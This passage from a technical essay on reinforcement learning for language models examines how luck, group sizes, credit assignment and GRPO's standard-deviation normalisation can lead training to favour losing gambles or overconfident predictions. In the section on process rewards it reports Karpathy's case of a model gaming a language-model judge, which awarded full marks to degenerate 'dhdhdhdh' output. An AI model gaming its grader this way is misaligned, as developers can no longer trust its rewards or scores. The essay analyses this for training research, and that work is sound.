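Pairing makes it harder to estimate how well a strategy does on average, because paired attempts all face the same chance events. For this estimate, G paired attempts give only as much information as G / (1 + (G − 1)λ) independent ones, where λ is the luck share. At a luck share of 0.35, eight paired attempts are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than three. A developer who pairs attempts therefore needs many groups, each with different chance events.

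### Better comparisons can still give noisier updates

Sakib uses a small example to show that pairing can make training noisier. A model chooses between two actions, one correct and one wrong, with equal probability. The grader never accepts the wrong action, but it rejects the correct one 10% of the time. The model makes attempts in groups of eight. In the paired design, the grader either works normally for the whole group or rejects every attempt in it.

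Pairing lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, as intended, but it raises the variance of the policy gradient estimate from 0.0026 to 0.0058. When errors are independent, a group usually loses at most one of its successes and still moves the model in roughly the right direction. Shared errors cause one group in ten to lose all its successes and produce no update, and these missing updates add more variance than the independent errors did.

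For this kind of grader error, Sakib proves that pairing reduces the gradient's variance only if

average of ‖g‖² < (1/G²) × average of Σ rᵢ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²

Here g is the group's update without grader errors, and rᵢ is 1 if attempt i is truly correct and 0 otherwise. Sᵢ is the direction of parameter change that makes attempt i more likely, and S̄ is the average of these directions. In the small example, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014, so the condition fails. The condition is easier to meet when successful attempts point in many different directions, as they may in a language model with millions of trainable parameters.

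Sakib checked the condition on eight saved versions of the back-office model, and it held for all of them, with the left side between 19% and 27% of the right side. Pairing lowered the gradient's variance by 21% to 30% under grader errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults. These figures have no error bars, and all eight versions came from only two training runs.

### What pairing did for learning

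Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, in two experiments. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight attempts at each of 24 prompts per step, for a total of 19,200 attempts. In one experiment, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. In the other, the tools worked but the grader rejected 10% of correct results. Each experiment had three pairs of runs, and both runs in a pair used the same tasks in the same order.

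Before most of these runs, Sakib registered a criterion for success. Pairing had to raise the average success rate over training by at least 0.03, with a gain in every pair of runs. The table shows the difference between the paired and independent designs. All figures count true successes, regardless of the grader's decision.

| Pair of runs | Tool faults, average during training | Tool faults, final test | Grader errors, average during training | Grader errors, final test |
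|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.054 | +4.0 points | +0.001 | +0.3 points |
| 2 | −0.002 | +1.0 points | +0.020 | +2.7 points |
| 3 | +0.059 | +10.2 points | −0.013 | +1.2 points |
| Mean | +0.037 | +5.1 points | +0.003 | +1.4 points |

Both experiments missed the criterion. Under tool faults, the mean was large enough, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to +0.078, but the second pair showed a tiny loss. Under grader errors, the mean was close to zero, with an interval from −0.029 to +0.033. The final test under tool faults is more encouraging, with 66.8% success for the paired design and 61.8% for the independent one. Sakib had seen results on the test tasks before most of the training, which slightly weakens this evidence.

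A separate test forced the first attempt at every change to the records to fail and checked whether the model recovered. Pairing raised success by 5.4 points on average during training (95% interval −1.0 to +12.2). This met the criterion registered for the test, although the interval included zero. Pairing also did no clear harm on two kinds of fault absent from training.

The results may be modest because pairing improved the comparisons between attempts but also reduced their number. Under tool faults, more than half of the paired groups gave every attempt the same reward, compared with about 13% of the independent groups. GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Sharing a severe set of faults can make all eight attempts in a group fail.

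Comparing training methods also requires repeated attempts, with each training run counting as one, and three pairs of runs are very few. When Sakib repeated one of the grader-error runs on different hardware, its average success during training was 0.902 instead of 0.852, a much larger change than the 0.003 difference between the designs. The study is still one of the closest to the question of luck in language model training, but it didn't give the model a tempting gamble and a better alternative. It therefore measures how luck slows learning in general, not how long a model keeps taking a gamble it inherited from pretraining.

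### How many attempts developers use

Published training runs on long tasks usually make 8 or 16 attempts per task. *VSearcher* (2026), a system for searching the web with text and images, made eight attempts at each of the 32 tasks in a batch, with a limit of two and a half hours per attempt. One pass through its 1,000 training tasks would take 8,000 attempts.

In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen models to build entire software repositories from written descriptions, using 16 attempts per task and 32 tasks per update. With a 122-billion-parameter model, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average, so 48 updates would take about 24,600 attempts and 47,000 agent-hours. The same number of updates raised a 2.4-trillion-parameter model's score on a test of repository building from 52.5% to 58.5%.

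If most tasks involve the same choice, that budget is more than enough to distinguish 50% from 60%, but not 49.5% from 50.5%. It is also small for a choice that appears in only one task in a hundred, which would get about 250 attempts.

Longer tasks make it harder to run large groups of attempts. *KLong* (2026) reports that a full task can take more than 12 hours, which makes training on complete attempts infeasible. Its method stops attempts early and lengthens the time limit in stages. This may work well for tasks that show steady progress, but it could hide the downside of a gamble. For example, if a shop simulation ends after the first month, a founder who borrowed recklessly may never have to repay the loan.

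Another approach is to reuse part of an attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, saved an agent's files and conversation after every turn so that the agent could resume a failed software task from the middle. Each group had two complete attempts and six branches from them. This reduced the time per training step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours and did better than ordinary GRPO on all three tests. On one of them, success rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 39.3%.

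In a task with environment luck, though, eight branched attempts provide less evidence than eight separate ones, because branches from the same attempt share any luck from before the split. When both complete attempts fail, the method also rewards the whole attempt leading to the first successful branch. A gamble that works 20% of the time would work in at least one of six branches 74% of the time. Software tests rarely depend this much on luck, but the method could favour gambles in a simulated market.

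Groups of several hundred attempts are practical when each attempt is short. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. They compared 16 attempts at each of 512 prompts with 512 attempts at each of 128 prompts. A strategy the model uses 1% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of 16 and in more than 99% of groups of 512.

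After a similar number of total samples, the larger groups had the better scores:

| Attempts per prompt | Samples generated | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |

The larger groups also wasted less work, because 62% of their samples came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41% for the smaller ones. But in a separate comparison at equal computing time, their average advantage was only 0.33 percentage points. The statistical test for that difference treats more than 10,000 test problems as the sample, so it shows that two particular trained models differ but doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. Liu and colleagues didn't try any group sizes between 16 and 512, and their tasks had fixed answers.

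There is less evidence that extra attempts help when outcomes are random. In *TSR*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses ice and may slide in a direction it didn't choose. With 16 attempts per task during training, the trained model succeeded 48.7% of the time. Generating 32 attempts raised this to only 49.5%, and generating 64 raised it to only 49.8%, although each update still used just 16 of them.

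A search that explored several moves at each turn and kept the most promising paths reached 60.7% success with the same budget as the 32-attempt version. Some of those paths were presumably lucky, but the model did better on new games without using the search, so it must have learned something more general. Very wide searches reduced success to 45.1%, which Djuhera and colleagues attribute to training data that had moved too far from the model's own behaviour. Selection for lucky slides might also have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

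The next table gives the number of attempts per task and per update. The last column applies the sample-size formula to a single task, assuming the model splits its attempts evenly between two strategies with success rates on either side of 50%. The values for small groups are approximate.

| Training run | Attempts per task | Attempts per update | Smallest gap one group can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
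| Sakib | 8 | 192 | 70 points |
| *VSearcher* | 8 | 256 | 70 points |
| Djuhera and colleagues | 16 | 256 | 57 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 512 or 768 | 57 points |
| Liu and colleagues, large groups | 512 | 65,536 | 12 points |

A single group of the usual size can therefore identify only very bad gambles. Detecting subtler ones requires adding up evidence across updates and tasks.

### Spending attempts where they help

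Developers can also give different tasks different numbers of attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that the model fails in all eight attempts and a moderate one that it solves in only some. Using four attempts on the moderate question and twelve on the hard one would keep the total at sixteen and make the model more likely to solve the hard question at least once.

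Several other methods work on the same principle. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate and divides a fixed budget to minimize the variance of the gradient. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into groups and moves attempts to the groups where they help most, while keeping the average at a set number, such as four. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) carries evidence about each prompt from one pass through the data to the next. Reusing evidence saves attempts, but some of it comes from older versions of the model, which may have used different strategies.

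For such methods, success rates alone can be misleading when tasks involve luck. A task whose outcome depends entirely on a coin flip has a success rate of 50% and produces many groups of attempts with both successes and failures, so it could look ideal for training even though no strategy improves the odds. Measuring the luck share would show that the variation came from the environment, but it takes many extra attempts. Sakib's method used 64 for each task.

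### How much one attempt can teach

Toby Ord argues more generally that reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ord estimates that a model in pretraining can learn about 3 bits from each token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets at most 1 bit from an entire attempt, which may contain 10,000 tokens or, for the longest tasks, more than a million.

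Dwarkesh Patel, writing on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast, adds that most attempts provide much less than 1 bit. If the success rate is p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A model that almost always fails learns little from another failure. Patel also notes that the gradient is very noisy at low success rates, because the occasional batch with a success causes a sudden jump.

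Environment luck makes the problem worse because some of the information in each result is about the luck. Suppose a developer knows that a plan succeeds either 50% or 60% of the time and considers both equally likely. The result of one attempt contains about 0.99 bits, but only 0.007 bits help show which success rate is correct. The useful information rises to about 0.28 bits if the two possible rates are 20% and 80%, and falls to 0.00007 bits if they are 49.5% and 50.5%. A success rate of 50% is therefore ideal by Patel's measure, but the results provide no useful information if chance alone decides them.

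Patel also suggests that a rule of thumb the model tries often can crowd out a more general strategy it seldom tries. He says this might explain why models can excel at programming contests yet leave obvious bugs in larger projects, but he doesn't test the idea.

There are good replies to the argument from information. Ord points out that the figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit in pretraining too. Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a careless online comment, is of little use, whereas whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Patel agrees that the bits from reinforcement learning are more useful, but says that a model can collect them efficiently only when it already succeeds fairly often.

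Correcting one luck-based strategy may not take much information. Choosing between two strategies takes a single bit, so training that supplies a thousandth of a bit per attempt could still settle the choice over many thousands of attempts. This low rate is a more serious problem for a model that inherited thousands of luck-based strategies, each suited to a different situation, because each would need its own evidence unless the model could generalise from the others.

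Developers can also give the model more than a pass or a fail. Ord suggests partial credit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Wang and colleagues scored unfinished work when an attempt ran out of time, so a nearly complete repository could earn more than an empty one. Partial credit separates good attempts from bad ones sooner, as long as it doesn't reward a lucky start.

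The events during an attempt contain far more information than the final score. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learned a great deal from starting several companies, but very little of it from the mere fact that a company succeeded or failed. In one of Liu and colleagues' *SPROUT* experiments, a model eventually solved 85.8% of the tasks when it used reports of failed software tests to decide how to resume its unsuccessful attempts, compared with 53.1% when it was given only the fact that they had failed. This experiment measured search rather than training, and the tasks weren't games of chance. But similar reports could help a model distinguish bad luck from a bad plan, since a log showing that the payment server went down would let it attribute the failure to the server, while a reward of 0 is the same whether the server or the plan was at fault.

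## Which steps of a successful attempt get the credit

Suppose a simulated founder mortgages the house, tests the product on customers and succeeds. Even if only the customer tests contributed to the success, an update based only on the final reward also makes mortgaging the house more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised this as a general objection to reinforcement learning in an October 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

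In Karpathy's example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He describes this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a single number at the end is the only feedback on the whole attempt. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had gone well. He adds that the methods in use before reinforcement learning were much worse.

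Good steps can also get the blame for a failure. Djuhera and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that searches for an item, opens the right page, picks the right colour and then fails to click the buy button. The reward is zero, so training discourages the three correct steps along with the mistake.

Karpathy describes the update accurately, since REINFORCE and GRPO give every token in an attempt the same advantage. But with a baseline, the 97 failed attempts also affect the update, and the model took wrong turns in those too.

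### Wrong turns in failed attempts

Suppose 40 of the hundred attempts include a wrong turn that wastes time but doesn't affect the answer. The average reward is 0.03, so each success has an advantage of 0.97 and each failure has an advantage of −0.03. The total push towards the wrong turn is the sum of the advantages of those 40 attempts, which depends on how many of the three successes happened to include it.

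| Successes that include the wrong turn | How often this happens | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | −1.2 |
| 1 | 44% | −0.2 |
| 2 | 29% | +0.8 |
| 3 | 6% | +1.8 |
| Average | | 0 |

On average, training neither encourages nor discourages the wrong turn. If the wrong turn halved the chance of success, the average push would be about −0.45, so training would tend to remove it. However, this batch has a 35% chance of reinforcing a useless step, sometimes strongly. Karpathy's complaint is about this noise, so an average of zero doesn't fully address it.

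### How noise grows with the number of steps

The problem gets worse in longer attempts. Suppose an attempt has T steps, and at each step the model chooses between two options with equal probability. Only one step affects the outcome. Its good option leads to success 80% of the time and its bad option 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, which we use as the baseline.

With a softmax policy, a success moves the score of every step by 0.25 towards the option the model chose, and a failure moves it by 0.25 the other way. At the step that matters, these movements average 0.15 towards the good option, with a standard deviation of 0.2. At each useless step they average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The total variance of the update is therefore

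0.04 + 0.0625 × (T − 1)

The useful part of the update stays at 0.15 however long the attempt is, while the noise keeps growing.

| Steps in the attempt | Noise with 16 attempts, relative to the useful part | Attempts needed for the noise to equal the useful part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 times | 2 |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 27 |
| 100 | 4.2 times | 277 |
| 1,000 | 13 times | about 2,800 |

The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T, but it can grow faster, as Jang explains. The variance of the update is the sum of T variances, one for each step, plus twice the sum of T(T − 1)/2 covariances, one for each pair of steps. In the example, the covariances are zero because the model makes each choice independently. If the steps all pushed the model's parameters in similar directions, the variance could grow with the square of T.

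Language model agents now make attempts long enough for this to matter. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one complete response from the model, often ending in a tool call. In one software-engineering setup, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times lower with 100 turns than with one, which agrees with the table if noise is measured by its variance.

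The noise would do little harm if every step had its own score. The model would learn the step that matters at the same speed in short and long attempts, and random changes to useless steps wouldn't affect success. In a language model, though, the same parameters produce every step, so random changes to one behaviour can disturb others. Trainers can limit the damage with smaller updates or more attempts, but this slows learning.

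### When a bad step keeps its place

Training can leave a slightly harmful step in place just because there are too few attempts. In the example above, about seven attempts are enough to push the important step in the right direction 98% of the time. If a step lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points, the same reliability would take about 10,000 attempts.

A bad step can also survive because it always accompanies a good one. Suppose customer tests raise the founder's success rate by 60 percentage points and the mortgage lowers it by 10, but the model always includes both or neither. Together they raise the success rate by 50 points, so training reinforces both. More attempts won't help unless some include the tests without the mortgage.

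A perfect estimate of each step's value wouldn't help either, because reinforcement learning can penalise a habit only when the model sometimes departs from it. If the model always mortgages the house after testing the product, its expected success rate after the tests already takes the mortgage into account. Taking out the mortgage then doesn't change that expected rate, so the step gets zero credit even though it is harmful.

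Training can make such departures rarer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. After 240 steps, the model gave nearly 100% probability to most of the tokens it wrote, in both right and wrong answers. They attribute this partly to applying the same advantage to every token in an attempt, which repeatedly strengthens whatever the model happened to write. If a useless step becomes almost certain, training has few attempts without it for comparison.

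### Estimating the chance of success from the middle

One remedy is to estimate the chance of success at every point in an attempt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this chance the value of a situation. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem before a step and an 80% chance after it, the step gets a credit of 0.5. A detour that leaves the chance at 30% gets no credit, even if the attempt succeeds.

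PPO gets these estimates from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that these predictions could be poor. It estimated the true values by having a 7-billion-parameter model continue from each point 256 times. Judged against these values, the value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training. A standard measure of the network's quality had looked good, so developers might not notice the problem.

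VinePPO replaces the network with new attempts. It works as follows:

- The model writes a full answer, and the program divides it into reasoning steps.
- At the start of each step, the program gives the model the text so far and has it finish the answer nine times.
- The share of correct answers is the estimated value at that point.
- Each step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets the same credit.

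Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, as assumed in the calculation above. VinePPO also reached PPO's best accuracy faster than PPO did. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it took a ninth as many updates and a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it took about a third as many updates and two thirds of the time.

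The credit for a single step is still noisy. At a true value of 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard deviation of about 17 points. The credit is the difference between two such estimates, which has a standard deviation of about 24 points. For a useless step, this is nearly 80% less variance than using the final reward as the credit.

Running these continuations also takes much more compute for agents than for short mathematics answers. Nine continuations at each of 64 turns would require 576 extra runs for a single attempt. If a full attempt takes four hours and the average continuation takes half as long, the extra runs would take about 1,150 agent-hours.

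Restarting is easy in mathematics because the text contains everything that matters. Restoring an agent's text history doesn't undo its changes to a database or a customer's annoyance with it, and Zhang treats restoring the text and restoring the environment as different experiments. A developer can save and reload the whole environment in a simulator, but not in a real market, where nobody can return to an earlier moment and try a different trade.

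Other researchers are trying to improve the value network instead, which avoids the extra continuations. *TPPO* (2026) changes the network so that it builds up the chance of success on a log-odds scale. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small network to estimate the value of both whole turns and the tokens within them. This network keeps only the early layers of a pretrained model to save computation. Both methods can still pass the value network's mistakes on to the policy.

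### Marking individual steps

Developers can also reward steps directly. These process rewards come from people, from programs that check intermediate results, or from another language model acting as a judge. Jang notes that they reduce noise by letting the trainer credit each step only with the rewards that follow it, since a step can't affect earlier rewards.

Scoring each step works only if the scores are right. Karpathy told Patel that training against a language model judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for hundreds, because the trained model finds flaws in the judge. In one case he recalled, the reward suddenly became perfect. The model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was not in the judge's training data, and the judge gave them full marks. Adding this case to that data would fix it, but he expects others to remain.

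Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that Zhang's survey covers, labels steps automatically. It labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer, so the labels depend on final answers rather than a judge's opinion. A model trained on these labels can then score new steps with little compute, but it may misjudge steps unlike those in its training data.

Another problem with adding up step rewards is that a model can raise its total by padding its answer with steps that look safe. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 1.9. Two more harmless steps at 0.9 would raise the total to 3.7 without fixing the bad one. PURE, also in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score from each point onwards instead of the sum, so padding doesn't help. Using the lowest score suits a proof, which a single error can ruin. It seems less suitable for business decisions, where one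 weak step may not matter much and a sensible risk may look bad in isolation.

### Separating skill from luck

Even accurate values can credit a step for good luck. In the simulated shop described earlier, the model has a 31% chance of success when it orders stock. That chance rises to 80% if demand turns out to be high, as it does in 30% of runs, and falls to 10% otherwise. When demand is high, a method that compares the values before and after this turn would credit the order with 0.49, although the model had no influence on demand.

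*Skill or Luck?* (2024) begins with two people who buy lottery tickets. One wins a million dollars, but both choices had the same expected reward, so the difference between them was luck. The same idea applies to each step of a longer task. Write r for the step's reward, V(s) and V(s′) for the values before and after it, and Q(s, a) for the average result of taking action a in situation s. Then

r + V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

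The first bracket is the advantage, or skill. The second is luck, because it compares what happened with what usually happens after the same action. In the shop, an ordinary order has an advantage of zero, and the whole 0.49 is luck. When demand is low, the luck is −0.21. The luck terms average to zero over many runs, but removing them makes each attempt more informative. Removing them requires an estimate of Q, and any error in it can make luck look like skill or the reverse.

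*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses later events to set the baseline. In the shop, the baseline would be 0.8 when demand was high and 0.1 when it was low, instead of 0.31 every time. A success would then have an advantage of 0.2 during high demand and 0.9 during low demand. This reduces the variance of the advantage by 48%, from 0.214 to 0.111.

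The baseline must not include information about the model's own actions. If it also used total sales, good pricing would raise the baseline along with the reward, and the model would get little credit for its prices. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train their system to extract information from later events but exclude anything about the agent's actions. This constraint is easy to state for an opponent's dice rolls but harder to guarantee for a customer's mood, which can depend partly on what the agent wrote.

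*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tests the distinction in a game much like a choice between a gamble and a reliable strategy. The first of 100 steps leads to either a luck branch or a skill branch. The luck branch gives an early reward half the time, whatever the agent does. The skill branch gives a reward only at the end, and only if the final action is right, but with the best play its average reward is twice that of the luck branch. The steps in between have no effect.

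Their method takes a finished attempt, replaces some of its actions with new ones sampled from the same policy, and simulates the result. Chance events stay the same wherever the situation and action still match the original, so the change in reward reflects the replaced actions more than luck. Averaging over different sets of replaced actions gives each action its share of the credit.

Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat the one Li and colleagues proposed. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the rewards, their method beat all the others, while PPO and REINFORCE failed to learn the best policy within 3,000 attempts. This is good evidence that luck can keep an agent favoring the worse gamble for a long time, even when it tries both branches. But the agents were small programs trained from scratch, and no one has shown the same result with a language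 model.

The method needs one extra simulated run per attempt in this game, but it learned from at most a quarter as many attempts, so it needed less simulation overall. In a second game it used 16 extra runs per attempt and needed fewer attempts, but not less simulation overall. A value network can replace part of each simulation, though its errors introduce some bias. All of this requires being able to rerun the task with chosen chance events.

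### Credit for turns in agent training

Methods for language model agents mostly give credit to whole turns. GiGPO (2025) looks for comparable situations in different attempts and compares what happened after the model acted differently in them. This needs no extra attempts, but it doesn't work for a situation that appears only once. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares each situation with all the others, giving more weight to those with similar meanings. It improved results with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But situations with similar descriptions can still differ in important ways, such as whether a customer has already paid.

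*HCAPO* (2026) has a language model score actions after telling it the outcome. This could bring back the problem with return conditioning, since a gamble that succeeded tends to look sensible in hindsight. *TreeHCA* (2026) also uses hindsight, but mainly to choose where to start new branches. It then credits each turn according to how its continuations ended, and corrects for having chosen the branches selectively. *TRACE* (2026) splits each attempt at its tool calls so that it can credit each call for what its result adds.

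Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the comparison most relevant to Karpathy's objection in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained models with GRPO, which gives every turn the same credit, and with GiGPO and PPO, which don't. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | FrozenLake | Programming | Tool use | Database queries |
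|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 56.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| GRPO | 78.0 | 66.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| GiGPO | 71.5 | 58.7 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| PPO | 85.0 | 64.8 | 48.0 | 45.0 |

Assigning credit more finely gave no consistent advantage. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO did better than GRPO on two of the four tasks, but with the other model it did worse on all four. With both models, PPO beat GRPO on FrozenLake and tool use but not on the other two tasks. The scores count a task as solved if any of eight tries succeeds. They therefore reveal little about reliability and are a weak test of whether a method removes luck-based strategies.

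Zhu and colleagues also compared individual steps by putting the 4-billion-parameter model, before and after GRPO training, in the same situations and sampling 16 actions from each version. The trained version's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. During training on programming, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097.

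The trained model was better than the original at recovering from mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next choice in about two thirds of cases. From those situations it went on to solve 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the original model.

This pattern fits Karpathy's description of wrong turns that persist because the model eventually reached the answer. But it could also arise without noise in credit assignment. If a model can fix a mistake and still earn the full reward, the mistake barely lowers its expected reward, so even perfect credit assignment would hardly discourage it.

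Zhu and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. They kept the credit method the same but varied the number of turns allowed in training from 10% to 100% of the maximum, so wasted turns sometimes led to failure. When they tested the models with a quarter of the usual turns, the success rate averaged 7.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. Step quality on programming tasks held steady or improved slightly, and results with the full number of turns were about a point better. Similarly, a simulated founder who can restart after bankruptcy without penalty may keep mortgaging the house until the reward counts the losses from the first bankruptcy.

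## Whether the training algorithm still aims at average reward

Anyone who expects reinforcement learning to correct luck-based strategies is assuming that each update moves the model towards a higher average reward. That average depends on how large each gain or loss is and how often it occurs. If a simulated founder who borrows heavily earns a little in most years and loses everything in one, borrowing is a bad plan only because that one loss is so large. Some common training methods shrink or ignore large losses, and others are designed to improve the best result instead of the average one. A model trained with these methods can learn to prefer a gamble that loses on average, even when it learns from its own fresh attempts.

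### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO usually divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which puts tasks with large and small rewards on the same scale. The division also biases the estimated advantage, because the divisor depends on the rewards and changes from group to group.

In an invented example, a model chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 99% and −200 with probability 1%. The gamble's average reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so the safe action is better. Each group has eight attempts, four with each action.

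In most groups, all four gambles win. The group's average is then (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/8 = 0.75, so each gamble is 0.25 above it. The standard deviation is 0.27, and dividing by it raises the advantage to 0.94. If one gamble loses, the four gambles average (3 − 200)/4 = −49.25 and the whole group averages −24.4, so the gambles' average advantage is −24.9. The standard deviation is then 71, and dividing by it shrinks the advantage to −0.35.

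| Gambles that lose | How often this happens | Gamble's advantage | Standard deviation | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.06% | +0.25 | 0.27 | +0.94 |
| 1 | 3.88% | −24.9 | 71.0 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.06% | −50.0 | 92.9 | −0.54 |
| Average | | −0.755 | | +0.88 |

On average, the undivided update makes the gamble less likely and the divided one makes it more likely. (The table's standard deviation divides by seven, one less than the group size. Dividing by eight gives +0.95 instead of +0.88.) The direction is the same in any group that contains both actions, so the divided update would move the model towards gambling every time.

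After division, the attempt that loses 200 has an advantage of −2.47, the lowest possible value for one attempt in a group of eight. A loss of 2 million would give practically the same advantage. Since the size of the loss barely affects the update, what matters most is how often the gamble beats the safe action. The gamble is the worse choice once its chance of disaster exceeds about 0.25%, but with division, the update favours it until that chance reaches about 25%.

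Further updates won't fix this, because the average update favours the gamble. Larger groups weaken the bias, since they nearly always contain a few disasters and therefore have similar standard deviations. But the divided update still slightly favours the gamble with 512 attempts per group, and turns against it somewhere between 512 and 1,024. Giving all the gambles in a group the same luck, as in Sakib's paired design, makes the problem slightly worse in groups of eight, raising the average from +0.88 to +0.92.

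Removing the division corrects the direction of the updates but makes their sizes uneven. The attempt that loses 200 then has an advantage of about −176, roughly 700 times the size of the usual 0.25. One update that large could disrupt the rest of the model's behaviour. Dividing by the same fixed number in every group would keep updates smaller without changing their average direction.

Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid this reversal in a task with a single choice and independent outcomes. A success gets a higher advantage than a failure would have, whatever the other seven attempts earned, so the action that succeeds more often has the higher average advantage. Division can even give rare failures more weight. One failure alongside seven successes has an advantage of −0.875 before division and −2.47 after. Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern in their mathematics training, where the advantages of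 successes shrank as the model improved and the rare failures had large negative advantages. But a ruinous failure still gets the same reward as an ordinary one.

### Overconfidence about random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect of division by training models to predict chance events. The model answers a yes-or-no question with a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

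In the first experiment, a minimal model answered 10,000 simulated questions from 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden chance of a yes answer. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The correct answers came from laboratory experiments, and the test covered genes whose reduction the model hadn't seen in training.

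The table gives the calibration error, which is the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model assigns 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, those predictions have an error of 0.2.

| Training method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 |
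| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the simulated questions, ordinary GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every category whose true chance was above 50% and 1% for every category below it. But when Bereket and Leskovec measured accuracy by whether each prediction fell on the right side of 50%, all four methods scored about 75% on the simulated questions and 67% or 68% on the genes. A developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the overconfidence.

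An example with two predictions shows the cause. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 70%, and half the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 90%. All of them are scored against the same outcome. If the outcome is yes, the 90% prediction gets 0.25 more reward than the 70% prediction (ln 0.9 − ln 0.7). If the outcome is no, the 90% prediction gets 1.10 less. On average it gets 0.15 less (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15), so training should discourage it.

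With two equal halves, however, the standard deviation is exactly half the gap between them. Dividing by it gives the bolder prediction an advantage of +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. A 90% prediction loses more than four times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, but division makes the two count equally. The update then favours whichever prediction scores higher more often, which is the more extreme one for any event more likely than not.

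Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the general case. Write p for the true chance of a yes. For a given prediction, r₁ is the reward if the answer is yes and r₀ the reward if it is no. The model's average rewards in the two cases are μ₁ and μ₀, and the typical standard deviations within a group are σ₁ and σ₀. The average advantage under GRPO is then roughly

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

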